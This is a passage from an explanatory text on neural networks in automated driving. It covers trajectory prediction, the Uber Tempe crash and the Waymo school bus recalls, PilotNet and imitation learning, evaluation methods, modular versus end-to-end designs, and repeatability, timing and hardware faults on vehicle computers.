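| 1 (an earlier method) | 1.29 | 3.28 | 61% |
| 2 | 1.04 | 2.60 | 49% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 2.23 | 37% |
| 5 | 0.78 | 1.87 | 28% |

Part of this gain is automatic, since adding another predicted path can never make the best one worse. The planner doesn't know in advance which of the five paths will prove most accurate, so it also needs good probabilities for them. Mines also differ from city streets, so the result may not carry over to urban traffic.

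Many newer predictors represent each lane and each track as a list of coordinates instead of drawing them in an image. This avoids processing a separate, mostly empty image for every road user. The predictors then relate the lanes and tracks to one another using attention, the central operation in transformers. Some also predict all road users together, so that two cars approaching a narrow gap don't both go first in the same predicted future.

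None of this gives an engineer a specification to test against. If the network gives a 20% probability that the woman will cross, and she crosses, the prediction isn't necessarily wrong. Only a large number of similar cases can show whether 20% was about right. Someone also has to decide whether the car should brake for a 20% chance, which is the same problem as choosing the score threshold, but at a later stage of processing.

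### The Tempe collision

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own developmental automated driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise the system. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the collision from the car's data. The table is based on its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

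| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stays in place |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stays in place |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stays in place |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 1.5 | other | stays in place, partly in the SUV's lane |
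| 1.2 | bicycle | in the SUV's lane, on a collision course |

The sensors had detected her when the SUV was about 110 metres away. But every time the label changed, the software discarded her past positions, so it could not calculate which way she was moving. When a label lasted long enough for a new track to form, the software applied the typical goal for that class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, that goal was to continue along the lane. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary.

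She was walking steadily from left to right. The system never labelled her a pedestrian, and even if it had, it would not have assigned her a goal, because she was not near a crosswalk. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation, the design did not account for jaywalking. The software could still have predicted from her observed speed that she would cross, but only if it had consistently labelled her a pedestrian.

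Uber had limited the system's braking to 7 m/s², and the deceleration could increase by only 5 m/s² each second. With those limits, the SUV, travelling at 71 km/h, needed about 41 metres to stop, so it would have had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before the impact. By then the system had been detecting the pedestrian for 3.5 seconds and was predicting that she would stay in the next lane. At 1.5 seconds before the impact, it planned to steer around her to the right, the direction in which she was walking.

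The system detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact and then did not respond for one second. Uber had built in this delay, which it called action suppression, to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. During the delay, the system was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator was supposed to take over, but the system did not warn her that the delay had begun. By the time it ended, the car could not avoid a collision within its braking limits. For that case, Uber had specified an audible alert and a gradual slowdown, without full braking to soften the impact. The SUV hit the woman at 63 km/h.

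The delay made the collision worse, but by then the braking limits mattered too. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the SUV would still have hit her at a little over 50 km/h if the system had braked as hard as its limits allowed from 1.2 seconds before impact. Under the looser limit of 20 m/s² per second that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit her at less than 40 km/h. To prevent the collision, the system needed to make a correct prediction earlier.

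Recognition and prediction both failed. The changing labels were recognition errors, and the prediction software turned them into a much larger error. It could have extended a straight line through the woman's past positions without any label. After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's positions when the label changed. Uber also removed the delay and allowed full braking to reduce the severity of a crash. It then replayed the sensor data through software from September 2018 and told the NTSB that this version would have recognised the pedestrian at 88 metres and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This was the company's own simulation of a crash it already knew in detail. The new version also contained other changes, so the simulation can't show how much each one contributed.

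The *Vehicle Automation Report* attributes the labels to lidar and radar, names no CNN, and doesn't link the car to the prediction method of Cui and colleagues. A reviewer could have understood and questioned the harmful rules about goals and past positions. The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The missing provision for jaywalking looks like a gap in the specification, which ISO 21448 calls a functional insufficiency.

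### The operator and the company

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road. Her phone was streaming a television show during the drive. While the SUV was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, including five of the last six seconds. When police repeated the approach under the same lighting, an officer in the car could see a similarly dressed pedestrian from 194 metres away. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

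Uber's design relied on that operator as the main safeguard in an emergency. Yet less than five months earlier, the company had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one (Fortune, 2019). Its self-driving unit also had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan. The NTSB listed poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and inadequate measures against complacency as contributing causes, and traced all three to the company's safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian's impairment, her crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

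Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever its ADS was driving. Both companies considered the systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The braking would have started only 1.4 seconds before impact, and in the 17 successful cases it slowed the SUV just enough for the woman to get clear. Volvo was testing its own system and assumed ideal sensors, so the real result might have been worse.

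### Waymo and the stopped school buses

A school bus letting children off can have the same bounding box as one waiting in traffic, but other drivers must stop and stay stopped while its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out. In October 2025, the US regulator NHTSA began investigating the robotaxi company Waymo after a media report about one of its cars. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes how the car came out of a side street, passed close to children leaving a bus, and turned left across the front of the bus.

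Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles that December. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the defect caused cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus to drive on too early. Waymo had programmed them not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. This feature had caused no such behaviour until a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the system sometimes treated the car as being in the bus's way and moved it on to make room.

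The cars had evidently responded to the bus but mispredicted what it would do. The recall report doesn't say that a CNN made the prediction, but it shows that changing one component can make an older, unchanged rule dangerous, so evidence for that rule may no longer hold after an update.

With the remedy, the software no longer prioritizes clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or stop arm out. Waymo installed the remedy on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. The company knew of 12 citations from police or other officials linked to the defect, and no collisions.

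The violations continued. By January 2026 the company had received at least four more in Austin, Texas, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Waymo replied that it performed better around school buses than human drivers. One of the January incidents had a different cause, according to the NTSB's preliminary findings, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January a Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

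In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had solved the problem. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents under review had happened after the remedy was in place. Waymo said it had received no citations since March, though a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited. NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the later incidents. In at least the 12 January incident, a person made the wrong judgement about the bus, so correcting the car's prediction software would not have been enough.

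## Networks that choose steering, braking and paths

Besides recognising objects and predicting their movements, a network can choose how the car responds, which other software did in the designs described so far. Developers usually train such a network on recordings of human driving. The simplest version converts a camera image directly into a steering command.

### PilotNet

The best-known example comes from the chip maker NVIDIA. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, trained a CNN to steer a car using one forward-facing camera. They called the system DAVE-2, and NVIDIA later renamed it PilotNet.

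The network's only output is 1/r, where r is the radius in metres of the turn the car should make. For a left-hand bend with a radius of 50 metres, the correct output is −0.02, and for the same bend to the right, 0.02. On a straight road the radius is infinite, which no network can output, but 1/r is 0.

A normalisation layer first rescales the image's pixel values in a way that training does not change. Five convolutional layers follow. The first three have 5×5 filters that move two steps at a time and the last two have 3×3 filters that move one step, so each value in the fifth layer depends on 61 × 61 pixels. Three fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from every unit of the layer before, then reduce the feature maps to a single number. The network has about 250,000 adjustable values, far fewer than current detectors have. The designers meant the convolutional layers to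 extract features and the fully connected ones to act as a steering controller, but they noted that the two jobs can't be cleanly separated because the network is trained as one piece.

PilotNet was trained to minimise the squared difference between its steering command for each image and the command a human driver had given at that moment. Nobody labelled lanes or kerbs, but its early layers still learned to respond to the edges of the road.

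By the end of March 2016 the team had recorded about 72 hours of driving, mostly in central New Jersey, by day and night and in rain, fog and snow. They used only the stretches where the driver stayed in a lane, took ten images per second, and included more bends than in normal driving.

Good drivers seldom drift to the edge of a lane, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of how to steer back. NVIDIA supplied these examples with two extra cameras, one on each side of the central one. The left camera's image looks much like what the central camera would see if the car were further to the left. The team paired such images with a steering command that would return the car to its proper position and direction within two seconds. They simulated further shifts and rotations by warping the images, assuming that the ground is flat and everything above the horizon is infinitely far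 away. This distorts cars, poles and trees, but the team did not consider that a big problem for training.

They tested the network first in a simulator, using recordings of about 100 miles of driving. The simulator shifted each recorded image to match the position to which the network had steered the car, and counted an intervention whenever the car was more than a metre from the lane centre. Assuming that a real driver would need six seconds to take over, straighten the car and hand back control, the team calculated:

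autonomy = (1 − number of interventions × 6 seconds / elapsed time in seconds) × 100

Ten interventions in ten minutes give an autonomy of 90%. On the road, the team measured the share of time the car steered itself, which was about 98% on a typical drive between two New Jersey towns. The car also covered 10 miles of motorway without intervention.

If each takeover lasts six seconds, a score of 98% means twelve takeovers an hour. The road figure excludes lane changes and turns from one road into another. It also excludes braking, because the network only steered. The figure is based on time rather than danger, so a drift towards an empty verge lowers it as much as a drift towards an oncoming lorry.

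Four years later, PilotNet could steer along motorways for an average of about 500 km before a human had to take over, compared with about 10 km for early versions. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports these figures for a single camera without lidar, radar or maps. The figures exclude places where motorways split or merge.

By then PilotNet produced paths for the car to follow instead of steering commands. The same steering angle can take two cars along different paths, depending on the vehicle and the road surface, and it does not show where the car will go next. The network produced seven paths, for staying in the lane, changing lanes or taking an exit, each made up of 100 points one metre apart. Navigation software chose among them, and a separate controller followed the chosen path.

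NVIDIA's PilotNet team concluded that hand-made interfaces between modules limit performance, and that high performance inevitably makes a network impossible to explain in detail. But they recommended using PilotNet as one component of a system with other sensors and maps. They described it as a research system and said that production systems are far more complex and include redundancy for safety.

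### Imitation learning

Engineers call this kind of training imitation learning, or behaviour cloning in its simplest form. The recordings provide pairs of an observation o and the driver's action a, and training looks for the weights θ that minimise the total difference between the network's actions and the driver's:

minimise Σ loss(network(o, c; θ), a)

The command c, for example "turn left at the next junction", is needed because the same image of a junction can require different actions depending on the route. The method is appealing because any car with a driver and a camera can produce training data, and nobody has to draw boxes around pedestrians in the images.

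The formula measures errors on images recorded during human driving. When the network drives, its own actions determine what the camera sees next. If it steers the car one degree off course at 50 km/h, the car is 73 centimetres to one side after three seconds. NVIDIA's drivers typically deviated from the lane centre by about 20 centimetres (one standard deviation). The network therefore receives a kind of image that is rare in ordinary recordings, and its next command is likely to be worse.

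These errors can accumulate quickly. A network that makes ten decisions a second, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake each time, makes an average of 0.06 mistakes in one minute, or 600 decisions. But if the car never recovers from its first mistake, every later decision is wrong too, and the average rises to about 18 (½ × 0.0001 × 600²). Doubling the length of the drive doubles the first figure and quadruples the second. Real networks fall between these two cases, which is why NVIDIA put so much work into examples of recovery.

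### Causal confusion

A network can also learn to react to something that merely accompanies braking. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera that sees both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings, so a network that learns to brake whenever the light is on will have a low training error. On the road, however, the network will not brake for a pedestrian, because the light comes on only after the car has started to brake.

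The dashboard light is a thought experiment. To test the idea, the three researchers added the player's previous action to the network's input in simple control tasks and video games. In Pong, this made the network better at predicting an expert's moves on new recordings but worse at playing. Across the tasks, networks with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to reach the same performance, or failed completely.

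They also cite another team's experiment, which trained two otherwise identical networks to drive in the video game GTA V and gave one of them the car's recent positions as an extra input. The network with this input predicted the recorded actions better, with an error of 0.83 against 0.99, but it drove little more than half as far as the other and needed 2.9 interventions against 1.3. One plausible reason is that a car that has been slowing down usually continues to slow down, so a network can predict most braking from past positions without learning what made the driver brake.

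In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) looked for the same problem in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Their network received one camera image, the car's speed and a route command, and learned from an automated driver that had access to the exact positions of everything in the simulation. A test drive succeeded if the car reached its goal in time without a collision. Running a red light did not by itself count as a failure.

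| Traffic | Successful drives, familiar town and weather | Successful drives, new town and weather |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 90% |
| Regular | 83% | 56% |
| Dense | 42% | 24% |

In one typical failure, the car stopped and did not move again. In the recordings, a stationary car, perhaps at a red light, is almost always still stationary a moment later, so the network had learned to associate low speed with not accelerating.

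The team trained networks on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, and the share of drives that failed in this way rose with the amount of data. In most conditions the networks trained on 10 hours did best, apparently because the additional hours mostly repeated similar situations.

Training the network to estimate the car's speed from the image as well partly solved the problem, because the network then relied less on the speed reading. In the new town and weather, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90% without traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but some cars still got stuck.

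### ChauffeurNet

In *ChauffeurNet*, Waymo researchers Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) tried to correct both problems through the training data and the loss. They used about 26 million examples, equivalent to 60 days of non-stop human driving. Their network takes as input a drawing of the scene from above, rather than camera images. Separate perception software produces the drawing, much as in the prediction method of Cui and colleagues. A CNN extracts features from the drawing, and a second network uses them to output the car's next ten positions, 0.2 seconds apart.

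Imitation alone was not enough even with this much data, and the car would get stuck behind parked vehicles or hit them. The team made four changes to the training:

- They altered recorded paths. They moved the car's position in the middle of a path by up to half a metre along each axis, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth curve from the original start through the new point to the original end. The second half of the curve is an example of recovery. Each altered path counted a tenth as much as a real one, so that the network would not learn to swerve.
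- They added penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. The human drivers had not crashed, so the team kept altered paths that hit other vehicles, which gave the penalties something to act on.
- They erased the car's past positions in half of the examples. Otherwise the network might learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car was already slowing down, and on its own it would then never stop.
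- In the final version, they switched off the imitation part of the loss at random for half of the examples, leaving only the penalties and a few supporting tasks.

The collision penalty is the average over all pixels of

B(x, y) × Obj(x, y)

where B is the network's probability that the car will occupy a pixel and Obj is 1 if another road user is there and 0 otherwise. Unlike the imitation loss, this states part of the safety goal directly.

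The team compared versions of the network in a simulator, with 20 variations of each situation. In one situation, the car approached a bend off-centre or at an angle. The network trained by plain imitation, even with the erased positions, never recovered. Adding the altered paths let it recover in the slower half of the variations, and the final version recovered in all 20. In another situation, the car had to pass a parked vehicle. The final version hit the vehicle in 10% of the variations, and the other versions hit it in about half. Some approaches were so fast that even a perfect driver might have failed.

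When it was behind a slow car, the final version twice tried to pass and grazed the edge of the road. A version that simply gave imitation less weight did better.

To check for causal confusion, the researchers ran 20 scenarios with a stop sign in the drawing and then without it, and did the same with other vehicles. The network responded correctly every time. This tests the cause directly because nothing else in the scene changes, but it is easy only when the input is a drawing. Twenty scenarios are also far too few to reveal a rare failure. Waymo's team later drove a real car with the network in place of the usual planner, and judged the network not yet fully competitive with conventional planning methods.

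### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Developers can test a driving network in two ways. In an open-loop test, they compare its planned path with the path a human driver took in a recording, without carrying out the plan. In a closed-loop test, the car follows the plan, on the road or in a simulator, so the network's next input depends on where the car has gone. Bansal and colleagues found that plain imitation had smaller errors on 10,000 recorded examples than their final version, although the final version drove much better.

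The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that open-loop tests cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or the ability to recover. These tests can also give a good score to a network that ignores the road. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023), Zhai, Feng and colleagues built a simple planner that used data such as the car's speed and past path but no camera or lidar. On nuScenes, a dataset also used to test detectors, the planner's average distance from the human path was about 20% smaller than that of planners that used camera or lidar data.

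This is possible because most driving is easy to extrapolate. A car going straight at 50 km/h will usually be 14 metres further along a second later, and moments in which a child runs into the road are a tiny part of any recording. Planners that use cameras can also rely on extrapolation. When they also receive the car's speed, acceleration and direction, those values largely determine the planned path, according to *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023).

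Wang, Jiang and colleagues at the car supplier Bosch compared published results for seven designs in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026). The rank correlation between the distance error and the closed-loop driving score was −0.36, too weak to distinguish from chance in such a small sample. UniAD had the smallest distance error, 0.73, but the second-lowest driving score, 38 out of 100. The design with the highest driving score, 66, had an error of 0.92.

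A newer open-loop benchmark, NAVSIM, did much better. It checks what would have happened if the car had followed its planned path for four seconds among the recorded traffic:

score = no collision × stays on the road × (5 × time margin + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12

A collision or leaving the road can reduce the whole score to zero. Across eight designs, the score's correlation with the closed-loop driving score was 0.90. The collision factor alone had a correlation of only 0.45, compared with 0.83 for progress, partly because all the designs scored about 98% or more on collisions. These correlations are rough because they are based on only eight designs and on figures taken from other publications.

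Closed-loop scores also need careful interpretation because they combine safety with other aims. Under one of the two scoring rules that Wang and colleagues describe, hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score for a route by 0.5, and each penalty for driving too slowly multiplies it by 0.7. A car that completes the route but hits a pedestrian therefore gets 50 points, while one that completes it with two penalties for slowness gets 49. The share of routes completed without any infraction is easier to interpret, and the best design in their collection reached 71%.

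Open-loop tests still have some use. In *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark with more varied traffic than nuScenes, the design with the largest distance error also drove worst, although the one with the smallest error again did not drive best. Harder recordings seem to make open-loop results more informative.

Closed-loop simulators can also give misleading results. In 2019, new versions of NVIDIA's PilotNet did better and better in simulation while their driving on real roads became less stable. The simulator created off-centre views by distorting recorded images in the same way as the training software. The network had learned to work out the car's position from distortions that don't occur on real roads, such as leaning lamp posts, and to steer back towards the path of the human driver in the recording.

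To measure the effect, Bojarski and colleagues drove the same motorway twice, once near the left edge of the lane and once near the right. In simulations based on the two recordings, a sound network should behave the same way both times. The affected networks often shifted towards the human driver's side by more than half of the driver's offset. Training on human-marked lane centres instead of the drivers' actual paths reduced the shift to less than 5% of the offset. The fault was another case of causal confusion, and the simulator had hidden it because it contained the same misleading cue as the training data.

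### Modular, end-to-end and language-based designs

The term "end-to-end" now covers much more than networks like the first PilotNet. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any system trained to produce the final path or driving action, even if it also outputs objects and lanes.

The traditional alternative is a modular stack, in which recognition, prediction, planning and control are separate parts with defined interfaces. Several of these parts may be neural networks, but engineers train, test and replace each one separately. If recognition passes on only a list of objects, that list is a complete record of the information the planner had about them.

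UniAD is a design in between, combining detection, tracking, mapping, prediction and planning in a single system. Training adjusts the earlier parts to help with the final plan. Engineers can display the boxes and predicted paths for any moment and compare them with what was there. However, such networks generally pass learned features from part to part as well as the outputs that people can read, so a pedestrian can appear correctly in the display and still have no effect on the planned path.

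Vision-language-action models also use language. Developers typically start with a model trained on large amounts of text and images, then train it further to turn camera images and a route instruction into a path. Some of these models express the movement as "action tokens", codes that they generate in the same way as words. A model might output the text "pedestrian at the kerb, slowing down" together with a path along which the car slows down.

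A model's statement that it slowed down for a pedestrian is convenient for a reviewer, but it does not prove that the pedestrian was the reason. Guan and colleagues list the link between language and action among the open problems, and note that earlier surveys paid less attention to whether language improves the driving itself or only the model's answers to questions. In the closed-loop results that Wang and colleagues collected, the language-based model SimLingo completed 67% of routes without an infraction, compared with 70% for SparseDriveV2, which does not use language.

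These results come from research systems. Guan and colleagues left out proprietary systems with too little technical detail to compare, so their survey cannot show how common each design is in cars on the road.

### The dispute over end-to-end training

Supporters of joint training object that, in a modular stack, engineers must decide in advance what recognition passes to planning, perhaps an object's class, bounding box and speed, and the planner receives nothing else. A pedestrian's glance towards the car could help predict whether she will wait, but this list omits it. Bojarski and colleagues argued in 2016 that joint training improves the driving as a whole, while separate training improves intermediate results that people chose because they are easy to interpret.

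The Tempe crash is a good example of an interface error, because a hand-written rule in Uber's software discarded the woman's past positions whenever her label changed.

The best reply is that investigators of the same crash could find that rule, and Uber could change it. If a single network had lost track of the woman, there would have been no rule to find, and retraining might have altered its behaviour in other situations. NVIDIA's project also moved back towards interfaces that people can read. By 2020 PilotNet was trained on lane centres that people had marked. It predicted lane boundaries and a path, and a separate controller did the steering.

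In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) advised that the standard should permit machine learning only inside individual components, using PilotNet as their example. ISO 26262 assumes a stable hierarchy of components, each with its own function, so that assessors can understand a complex system piece by piece. An end-to-end network such as PilotNet has no such hierarchy. Even if researchers identified a group of units that worked as a lane detector, retraining on slightly different data could change that structure arbitrarily, and the earlier assessment would no longer apply.

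Two years later, Codevilla and colleagues found evidence of this instability by training two networks that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. One had more collisions, while the other tended to stop for no reason and run out of time. From twelve training runs, they estimated that the success rate in traffic could change by up to 42% between runs.

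The strongest objection to the advice is that dividing a system into components does not make the learned ones verifiable. Salay and colleagues themselves suggest that recognising pedestrians may be impossible to specify, so a separate detector does not meet the standard's assumptions either. Retraining can also change a detector unpredictably. Codevilla and colleagues point out that a modular planner cannot recover an object that the detector missed. A jointly trained planner may still receive some trace of the object in the features.

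Newer designs also address part of the argument about stability. In a network like UniAD, the training labels define what each intermediate output means, so engineers can repeat the same detection tests after every retraining, even though the weights have changed. If the network outputs a path, separate software can check it against fixed rules before the car follows it.

But the detection tests do not show that the plan uses the detections properly, and the advice of Salay and colleagues matters most for this problem. Recognition has to be learned in either design, but engineers can write down much of what a plan must do, such as stopping at a red light or keeping a certain distance from the car in front. If they train planning and recognition as one network, they can no longer verify the planning separately against those rules.

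## Repeatability, timing and hardware faults on the vehicle computer

Whether a network only detects pedestrians or also plans the path, it runs as a program on a computer in the car. People who call such a program "deterministic" may mean any of three things:

- Repeatability: the same input always gives the same output.
- Bounded timing: the output always arrives within a fixed time.
- Known behaviour: somebody knows in advance what the program will do on every possible input.

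A short hand-written rule such as "brake if an obstacle is less than 21 metres away" can be repeatable, always on time and known in its behaviour on every input. A network with frozen weights can be repeatable and always on time, but nobody knows its behaviour on every input. Even PilotNet's small images, 200 × 66 pixels in three colours, consist of 39,600 values between 0 and 255, so the number of possible images has more than 95,000 digits. An engineer can calculate the steering command for any one of these images but can't check them all.

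### Why the same network can give different numbers

Computers usually store a network's values as floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven. The computer rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result:

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 = 0

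In the second line, the sum in brackets should be −99,999,999, but the nearest number the format can hold is −100,000,000. The differences in a real network are usually far smaller, but the network does many additions. A filter with 576 weights adds up 576 products for every output. A graphics processor (GPU) splits these products into groups, adds up the groups in parallel and then combines the partial sums.

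Some programs combine the partial sums in whatever order the parallel calculations finish. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024), Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues repeated one such sum ten times on an ordinary processor and got five different results, which agreed in their first 15 digits. With a fixed order, all ten results were the same.

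A change of chip or software can also change the order of additions. GPU libraries contain many versions of the same matrix multiplication and select one to suit the chip and the size of the layer. A single GPU typically gives the same result every time, but two different GPU models are not guaranteed to use the same version, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). A new compiler may regroup additions, or merge a multiplication and an addition into one step that rounds once. Precision can also drop without the developer noticing. By default, modern NVIDIA GPUs typically run nominally 32-bit matrix multiplications in a format that keeps only about three digits of each input, so an input of 1.0004 becomes 1.

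*INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra, 2026) measured how changing only the software library that does the calculations, on the same chip, affects a small CNN that sorts photographs into ten classes. The outputs differed for all 1,000 test images, agreeing on average in 15 of 23 binary digits, but the predicted class never changed. With one standard library, the outputs were identical to the last bit on four boards with three kinds of processor. The network was right on only 63% of its test set, so the boards must have given identical wrong answers for hundreds of images.

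These small differences matter when a score is very close to a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a pedestrian who scores 0.5000001 on the test computer and 0.4999999 in the car will be missing from the car's list of objects. This should be rare, and the network was already close to missing such a pedestrian on the test computer.

The differences disappeared when the two researchers converted the network to 8-bit integers, a step called quantisation. Integer addition needs no rounding, so its order doesn't matter. Two much larger quantised CNNs also gave identical outputs on two kinds of processor, for 500 images each. Order still matters on hardware that caps intermediate sums, as some x86 processors do. With a cap of 32,767, the sum 30,000 + 10,000 − 10,000 comes to 22,767 if the computer adds first and 30,000 if it subtracts first.

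The researchers tested small hobby computers rather than the accelerators used in cars, but the arithmetic is the same. A carmaker can fix the order of operations or use integer arithmetic, and can freeze the chip, compiler and libraries along with the weights. The safety tests then have to use the network exactly as installed in the car and record which library ran. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra excluded some of their own runs because the software had accepted a request for one library and silently used another.

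### Timing

If a camera delivers 30 images a second, the network has 33 milliseconds to process each one. At 50 km/h, the vehicle travels another 1.4 metres for every 100 milliseconds of delay.

A feed-forward CNN, in which data pass through the layers once without looping back, suits such deadlines well because the layer sizes determine the number of operations. A layer with 73,728 weights and an output map of 120 × 68 cells needs about 602 million multiplications, whether the image shows an empty road or a crowd. In *DeepPicar*, Bechtel, McEllhiney and colleagues (2017) ran PilotNet's architecture on a Raspberry Pi 3, the computer of a model car that cost about 70 dollars. Over 1,000 images, the network took 18.5 milliseconds per image on average and never more than 19.3. Its accuracy, however, varied significantly with conditions such as lighting.

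A program can take longer to run than the longest time anyone has measured. For conventional control software, engineers can calculate an upper limit, the worst-case execution time, from the program's instructions and the design of the processor. *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) does this for CNNs in aircraft. The ACETONE tool turns a trained network into plain C code, and an analysis program then calculates a limit for each layer. For a network based on the image classifier GoogLeNet, the limits added up to 29 billion processor cycles. That would be about half a minute at a billion cycles per second, far too long for a car. Spreading the work over four cores reduced the total by only 8%. The analysis assumed a different processor from the one the team used to run the code.

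A limit is harder to calculate when several programs share the same memory. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues left the details of this interference out of their study and instead added a margin to every limit. Bechtel and colleagues measured how large the interference can be by giving the network its own core while the other three cores ran programs that only wrote to memory. The control loop, which normally took 46 milliseconds on one core, took up to 11.6 times as long, or more than half a second. Reserving part of the processor's cache for the network did not solve the problem, but limiting how fast the other programs could access main memory did.

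Those programs were designed to cause as much interference as possible. Even with less extreme interference, average times can be misleading. In *Architecture Dependent Temporal Observability Under Deployment Interference in Edge Inference Systems* (2026), memory pressure raised the average running time of a network on NVIDIA's TensorRT software by 20%, from 1.23 to 1.47 milliseconds, but the slowest of 2,000 runs took 6.79 milliseconds.

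A detector's workload also depends on the image when it removes duplicate boxes, because it compares the boxes in pairs. There are 4,950 pairs for 100 boxes and 499,500 for 1,000. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024), which studies attacks meant to delay detectors, identifies this quadratic growth as a weakness. A simple remedy is to limit the number of boxes. *BlitzNet* (2017) describes a detector that keeps only the 400 highest-scoring boxes in each class before comparing them, so there are at most 79,800 pairs per class, and reports that this hardly affected accuracy. In a very crowded scene, however, such a limit could remove a real pedestrian's box.

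Liu, Wang and Shi (2022), in *Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving*, measured how the number of detected objects affects processing time. Post-processing time had a correlation of 0.98 with the number of objects for the two-stage detector Faster R-CNN, and 0.43 for the one-stage detector YOLOv3. When they added very heavy artificial rain to the images, Faster R-CNN's average total time fell from 321 to 309 milliseconds because it detected fewer objects.

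### What one flipped bit can do

Cosmic radiation or electrical interference can flip a bit in a computer's memory without damaging the chip. How much harm this does depends on which bit it is. A 32-bit floating-point number has one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent E and 23 for a fraction:

value = ± 1.fraction × 2^(E − 127)

A weight of 0.5 has E = 126, or 01111110 in binary. If the first of these eight bits flips, E becomes 11111110, or 254, and the weight becomes 2^127.

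| Flipped bit | New value of the weight |
|---|---|
| Last bit of the fraction | 0.50000006 |
| First bit of the fraction | 0.75 |
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Last bit of the exponent | 1 |
| First bit of the exponent | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

A CNN applies each weight across the whole image, so a flipped bit in a weight can corrupt a whole feature map for every image until the computer reloads the weight. A flipped bit in an activation, a value that a layer has calculated, affects only the current image.

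Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, flipped one randomly chosen bit per image in three CNNs that classify photographs, and counted the images that the network classified correctly before the flip but not after it. Flips in weights caused such errors in 1.8% to 2.4% of cases, and flips in activations in 1.3% to 1.6%. Almost all the errors from weights came from flips in the first exponent bit, which is only one bit in 32, and this explains why most flips did no harm.

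Values as large as 10³⁸ are easy to detect. The team ran each network on 143,000 training images and recorded the highest and lowest values at selected points between its layers. In one of the networks, ResNet-50, the highest values ranged from 1 to 45, depending on the layer. During operation, an added check compares every value with the recorded limits. This method, called range supervision, detected about 99% or more of the flips that led to a misclassification.

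The check can also correct the value, for example by setting it to zero. To test this, the team flipped ten sign or exponent bits at once. With flips in the weights, at least half of the images were misclassified without protection, compared with about 1% when the check set out-of-range values to zero. Some flips led to infinite or undefined results, which the team counted separately. A computer can readily detect these, but the car then has to repeat the calculation or switch to a fallback.

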